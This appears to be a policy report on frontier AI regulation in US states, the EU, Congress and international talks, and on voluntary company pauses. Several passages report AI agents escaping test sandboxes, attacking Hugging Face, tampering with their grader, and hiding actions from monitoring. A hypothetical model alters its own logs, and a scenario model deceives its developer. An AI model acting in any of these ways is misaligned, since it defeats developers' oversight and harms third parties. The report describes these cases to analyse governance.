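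Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. That description fits Agent-4 quite well, though OpenBrain's lawyers could have argued that the company's evidence was inconclusive.

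The other definitions are narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so if a foreign government stole the most powerful model in California and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would require developers to report the theft itself. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, that would usually fall outside California's definition too, unless the agent had deceived its own developer or caused enormous damage.

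California also leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, which has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but no regulator decides whether they are good enough. The developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement discourages developers from quietly backing away from a safety promise, but not from doing so openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

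An earlier version of the bill was somewhat stronger. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters responded to objections by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

### What New York and Illinois added

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. But New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and large developers must register with the state and help pay for a new office that oversees them.

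This office, called DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". So New York could require more information from developers without passing another law. A new state centre at Binghamton University will also evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

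New York's legislators dropped their strongest measures from the final law. The original bill required outside audits. As late as June 2025, MultiState reported, the bill would also have banned a developer from releasing a model it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists neither measure among the final law's duties.

Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer must publish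 a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, so a company that promised little in its framework could pass. Under Anthropic's 2026 proposal, the evaluator would also have to judge the developer's conclusions about risk.

California moved to oversee AI auditors in September 2026, with SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify that AI models met safety standards. Such oversight addresses a weakness in any system where a developer chooses its own auditor, but California's frontier law still doesn't require developers to be audited.

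### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market must generally keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above this threshold but below the three states' threshold. The Act also sets no revenue threshold for these duties, so they apply to a startup that trains a very large model before it has many customers.

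The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs far in advance, so the notice could arrive during training. This requirement is the closest existing substitute for the reporting duty that President Trump revoked, although it covers only models meant for Europe and doesn't create a register of American chips.

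Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.

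| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety tests | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework | Required, including adversarial tests |
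| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

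### One model from training to release

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model in Texas in 2028 and plans to sell it in the United States and Europe. The training run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes about 87 days.

The company needs no one's permission to begin the run. It has already published its framework and registered in New York and Illinois, but those registrations mainly identify the company, its owners and the people officials should contact, and don't describe the run. The model passes the EU threshold on the third day. If the company knew at the start that it would, it has two weeks from the start to notify the Commission. On day 29 the model passes 10^26 FLOP and becomes a "frontier model" in all three states, but even then none of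 them requires a separate notice about it.

After training, the company's engineers spend three months using the model to help build its successor. The company sends the states summaries of any risk assessments it does of this work. One Monday, an engineer discovers that the model has been altering its own activity logs to hide what it does. If this materially increases catastrophic risk, the company must report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday, and to California within 15 days. State officials could pass the report to the federal government, but none of the three laws lets them make the company stop using the model.

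When the company releases the model, one transparency report could satisfy all three states, but the EU also requires test results and documentation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can have the model taken off the European market. The company would lose those customers but could keep selling the model in the United States and using it to build the next one. The Illinois auditor might not examine the company's conduct until months later, since the audit is annual.

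State laws come closest to providing what the plans needed from federal law when a rule in one place helps people everywhere. Someone in Ohio can read a safety report that a company publishes to comply with California law. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) even calls the three laws a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Illinois's audits also help people outside the state, because the auditor examines a framework that covers the company's models wherever people use them.

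A restriction in one state doesn't protect people elsewhere in the same way. No state licenses training, keeps a national register of computing clusters or puts controls on chips, and none could lead a treaty. The EU goes further than any state only on mandatory evaluation, but EU testers have no access to classified American information about weapons.

### Constitutional limits on the states

States could go somewhat further than they have. Courts read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against businesses from other states or excessively burdening trade between states, but a state can still set some rules about what companies sell within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though almost all the pork Californians ate came from other states.

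California could probably require a safety test before a company sold a model to Californians. It would have much more trouble defending a law that required developers to get its permission before training a model in Texas, because that would directly regulate work in another state. It could license training in data centres within the state, but a developer could easily build somewhere else. ControlAI's training licence would therefore have to be law in every state that might host a large data centre, not just in a few willing ones.

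The Constitution limits states more strictly in foreign affairs. They cannot make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for binding agreements with foreign governments. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma, because the law interfered with the sanctions Congress had chosen. A state that tried to run its own chip export controls would face the same objection.

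Even disclosure laws carry some legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report whether a model can help make a virus would be easier to defend, because such reports are more factual and less political, but a developer could still sue.

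### Enforcement

Outsiders can't yet say much about how well SB 53 works. California keeps the incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

State attorneys general have made more use of older laws. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that many states have sued AI companies over harmful conversations with chatbots. A few have filed or are considering cases about AI agents that intruded into other organisations' websites. They have generally relied on consumer protection law. One reason may be that California's narrow definition of an incident would exclude most intrusions that didn't injure anyone.

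On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, though she was still recruiting lawyers for it. State officials may also be able to pool what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests passing confidential safety reports between states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

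A more basic problem is that the fines are small. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Executives might still obey to avoid an embarrassing lawsuit, or because they want to anyway. But the plans depended most on companies obeying when they thought a competitor was about to overtake them, and a company in that position could treat the fine as a minor expense.

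States may become more ambitious in 2027. Lau and colleagues count six more states where Democrats won full control in November 2026, and Democrats also gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Hochul is considering requiring "kill switches" that would isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This would go beyond disclosure, but a switch is useful only if someone has the authority to use it and is willing to do so in time.

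### The fight over preemption

Federal law could remove all of this by preempting, or displacing, state law. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. In *AI 2027*, the president controls OpenBrain through a contract. A real president with a similar contract might be able to keep some information from California without help from Congress.

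In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the first big attempt at preemption, a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation that Senator Ted Cruz had championed.

President Trump then tried to act alone, signing Executive Order 14365 in December. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. The department could refer laws to a new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department if they distorted AI models' "truthful outputs", burdened interstate commerce or raised other constitutional concerns. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a law was invalid.

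The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. By May, Commerce still hadn't completed its list, and National Law Review reported delays at two other agencies that were supposed to help. Companies had to keep obeying the state laws.

In March the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework asking it to override state AI laws. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* quotes the administration's warning that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm innovation and the US position in the AI race. The framework had no legal force of its own.

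The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal rules on transparency and audits. According to Mondaq, "development" meant anything a developer does before it deploys a model. States could still have regulated how people used AI and enforced general laws on privacy and consumer protection.

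The draft would have replaced the state rules that applied to the San Francisco company while the model was still inside its offices. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the three-year override would have lasted until the end of 2029. *AI 2040* predicts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing.

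The safety rules moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. After the midterm elections, Politico reported that Trahan was revising it and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the report, the new version would displace only state laws that were less strict than the federal one. States could then still require audits or kill switches.

### The case for one national rule

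There are good reasons to want a single federal law. An AI model is available nationwide as soon as it goes online, and a developer regulated by 50 states could face a different definition of an incident in each. California's legislature influences what people across the country can buy, but only about one American in nine lives there, and the rest can't vote its members out. Federal officials also know more about weapons than state officials do, which is one reason Anthropic preferred a federal law.

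The patchwork of state laws isn't very serious so far, at least for frontier safety. Three states use the same thresholds and require almost the same reports, and a company can meet all three incident reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's move closer to California's law as a step towards reducing the patchwork. The problem could become more serious if the states where party control changed in November pass different rules.

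The argument supports replacing state rules with a federal rule that does at least as much. It gives little support to the 2025 moratorium, which included no replacement for them. A weak federal law that overrode state rules could leave the public less protected than it is now.

Congress could remove much of the duplication without overriding state laws. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. Illinois's bill would allow this for the whole law, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

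## Can a slowdown or a treaty begin without Washington?

No state or European law can make an American company stop training a model. Without a federal law, a slowdown would have to start with the companies or with foreign governments that control something the companies need. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, Anthropic postponed its next model, and the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks.

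### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents broke out of their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal problems of slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

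On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, and they sought Washington's help even though their employers could have slowed down on their own. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

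Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He argued this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

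His plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as some regulators already have inside banks. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

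Only the first step requires no cooperation from others, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

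### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, mainly to prepare them for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
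| Anthropic, from November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety work during its pause.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and move between systems, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

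Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review of the company's systems. One of the weaknesses they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Outside evaluators can find things that a company has missed, but a competitor that had paused in step with OpenAI would have needed to know about the restart when it happened.

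Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November, when Amodei published a second essay. In it, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also introduced, on a trial basis, a 14-day wait between training a new model and using it for research on the next model's capabilities. It moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

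Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

### Why companies want the government involved

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are level, and each would spend three months on safety if the other did too. Anthropic would fall three months behind if it stopped alone, but neither would lose ground to the other if both stopped. Each would need evidence that the other had stopped, which embedded evaluators could provide. According to the legal publication Lawfare, one leading developer has said it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so.

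A third company can still spoil the arrangement by continuing to train. It gains three months on the other two, and more if they are more careful. Amodei considers regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). American regulation wouldn't cover Chinese developers, so he also wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China while others slow down.

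The companies' other problem is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two carmakers can warn each other about a faulty brake part, but if they agreed not to sell a better car until 2028, they would deprive their customers of it. Holland & Knight warns that a court could likewise see an agreement on the pace of AI as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protection for joint research covers only part of what the companies might want to do.

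Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver". In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He suspects that they want to keep new competitors out.

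Other officials think the companies are exaggerating the problem. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any developer with a concern to discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said OpenAI had already been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

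These views conflict less than they seem to. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, so OpenAI can probably tell Google how its agents escaped. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. An agreement to slow down would have to cover both.

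A lawsuit may answer this question. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that they illegally agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The claim may well fail, but if it succeeds, executives will have good reason to stop saying publicly that they would pause if their competitors did. Such statements are one of the simplest ways to start a joint pause.

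The government could help without passing a law. The Justice Department already reviews business plans in advance and tells companies whether it intends to challenge them, and it is reportedly considering new guidance. Such help wouldn't necessarily stop consumers from suing, but it would require much less of Washington than a licensing agency, and an administration that opposes regulation might agree to it.

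### Is voluntary action enough?

A company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission. Kanter made the same point when he said that AI firms don't have to coordinate "in order to deliver safe and secure products". No government ordered any of the four pauses, and they happened sooner than Congress could have passed a law. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators almost immediately. By the end of September, six companies had promised outside audits in the White House Accord.

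Amodei believes that good practices spread through competition for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This could plausibly spread a practice that takes little effort, such as a better test, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to give up a year of progress.

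OpenAI's pauses are also weak evidence of restraint, because both followed failures of its security. Any company might stop work to repair a system that its products had just escaped from. It would be harder to hold back a model that seemed to behave well and that customers wanted. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since no incident forced it, but it would take almost nine delays of that length to gain one of the extra years Amodei wants.

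Amodei's second essay also sets out principles for a law stricter than what Anthropic does voluntarily. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying. It would also let regulators block the training of models above certain levels of ability if their safeguards were inadequate. In June, Anthropic had not asked for regulators to have power over training.

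Critics disagree about what is wrong with voluntary pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, encourages others to race too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, has a bill with Senator Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

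The American Conservative suspects that pacing would create a cartel, and it questions whether the evaluators are independent. It says Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If so, Accenture would have a strong reason not to upset its client. Amodei's evaluators would report problems rather than order a company to stop, so their value depends heavily on their willingness to publish unwelcome findings.

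So far, companies have stopped for days or weeks, usually to fix something. Nobody has shown that several of them can slow down together for a year while a competitor catches up.

### A coalition of middle powers

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan relies on persuading lawmakers country by country. A related proposal, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give those countries a way to put pressure on the superpowers. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, who are linked to ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, published it in late 2025. Middle powers are countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but little chance of building superintelligence first. They would be at the mercy of whichever superpower won the race, and their people would die with everyone else if nobody could control the superintelligence.

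Under the proposal, these countries would sign an agreement without waiting for the United States or China. They would prohibit dangerous AI development at home and let other members verify compliance. They would then restrict trade with countries that stayed outside, starting with the inputs AI developers need. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the members would escalate towards wider sanctions and isolation. As a last resort, they could treat the attempt as a threat to their survival that justified self-defence. The coalition would grow until the superpowers preferred to join.

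The middle powers do have one strong means of pressure, which is their control over the chip supply. Frontier developers need a constant supply of new chips to keep scaling up their training runs, and they can't get enough without Taiwan's factories and the Dutch company ASML's machines. If both stopped supplying the United States, American developers could keep using the chips they had but would struggle to add more, which could slow them considerably within a couple of years. The embargo would also have to cover China, because otherwise the race would continue with China in the lead.

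But the United States can put pressure on the same countries. Taiwan depends on American weapons and support against China, and the Netherlands depends on the American military through NATO. The Dutch company ASML also uses American parts, which gives Washington a legal basis for restricting its sales. A Dutch government would have to risk its alliance with the United States to prevent something that many of its voters may not believe is coming.

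The United States also controls who receives Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department's November rule against Chinese firms renting chips abroad requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Malaysia joined a coalition against American developers, Commerce could refuse licences to Malaysian companies while American ones continued to build data centres there. Malaysia could still legally send inspectors into those data centres or cut off their electricity, but it might then lose the investment.

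The United States can also cut off other countries' access to its AI models. The June order against Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, but a future order might be easier to limit to foreigners. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American models and cloud services would suffer quickly if it lost them, whereas a chip embargo against the United States would take years to do as much harm.

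Force isn't a credible threat against a country with nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness without American support. Its first article lets only members own chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders (Scher and colleagues). Those rules make sense for a coalition that already controls the supply of chips. A coalition of middle powers could make superintelligence more expensive to build and perhaps delay it, and its threats would have more influence if Washington was undecided. It probably couldn't prevent superintelligence if the United States was determined to continue.

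### The US-China dialogue

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called this the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to use the term "artificial intelligence" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

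The US and Chinese governments said their next talks on AI would take place in November. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

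On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). News reports from Shenzhen don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, so the presidents' meeting may have been the only exchange that month.

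The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so it would have to rely on what developers volunteered or reported under state laws. Even an incident channel would therefore work better with some domestic regulation.

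None of this comes close to a limit on training. Promises about how to use AI and a communication channel come early in the steps MIRI sketched, well before any negotiation over limits. Bessent, who leads much of the American effort, says US developers must keep their technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

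Each side also suspects the other's motives. Commerce issued its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. When Amodei published his first essay, the Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Combining a joint slowdown with tighter export controls, as Amodei proposes, may be sensible from an American point of view, but a Chinese official could easily see it as a request to stay behind.

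### Treaty steps other states could take first

Other countries could adopt a treaty among themselves at any time, and they already have texts to start from. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a text two years before MIRI's draft, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. But a treaty without the most important countries may change little. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

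The most useful early steps would be for members to register chips, run trial inspections, agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, and warn one another when one happens. The registers and inspections could cover the data centres that American companies operate on members' territory. China might join some of this work through the United Nations, since it already favours a UN role and the work would not require it to limit its own training.

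A treaty needs American consent once it has to restrain the leading developers. Inspectors can't enter a data centre in Texas without it, and Nvidia is unlikely to give a foreign agency its full sales records if Washington objects. Without American consent, a limit on training would not cover most of the companies it was meant for.

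## Could a willing federal government arrive in time?

The US government may be closer to agreeing to regulate frontier developers than it was when the plans appeared. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some of them want to regulate or even ban the most powerful AI. If they succeed, the plans will have been right to expect federal regulation but will have expected it too early. But Donald Trump remains president until 20 January 2029, and some developers expect to automate their own research before then.

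### The midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with three races still undecided in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Democrats also flipped nine Senate seats, the most in any midterm since 1958, and will hold 56 of 100 (KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026)). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

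In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This doesn't show that voters want Congress to halt superintelligence. Voters also passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centres, but Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes these mainly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters with those worries may have no opinion on how companies should test their models.

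The incoming leaders have made few commitments on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer won another term as the Senate Democrats' leader on 1 December, defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer hasn't taken a position on that idea. The party's plans for its first 100 days focus on the cost of living and on investigating the administration, so AI bills will have to compete for time.

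### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the best prospects is probably the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), because both parties have supported it. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and three of its six original sponsors were Republicans (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

The act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties would apply to "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. Like California's law, it would require them to publish a safety framework. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for its contents, and an independent auditor would check every year that the developer was following it.

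"Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the under secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. This is the bill's strongest mandatory evaluation, but the standard is loose. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected AI to cure many diseases could accept a considerable chance of disaster.

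A large developer would have to register to develop or operate a frontier model. The company would only have to name its owners, offices and contacts and pay a fee, so registration would not amount to licensing. It would not bring back compute reporting either, because the company wouldn't have to list its training runs or chips.

Emergency orders come closer to licensing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

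If this law had applied to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, the company would have had 72 hours to tell the under secretary once it reasonably believed that Agent-4 was deceiving it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenBrain's verifier then judged the risk imminent, it would have had up to 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, who could have stopped all internal use of the model. A provisional order followed by a final one could have lasted 135 days, a little longer than the delay that saves humanity in the slowdown ending. But the Secretary works for the president, who had already sided with OpenBrain in the scenario.

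The act would also let a developer demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and it would bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. So Commerce probably could not send another secret letter like the one about Fable 5 on that ground.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, Saxena reported. By the start of December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was instead working on her revised version, which would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement). If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors have to reintroduce it.

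### A ban, a kill switch and federal testing

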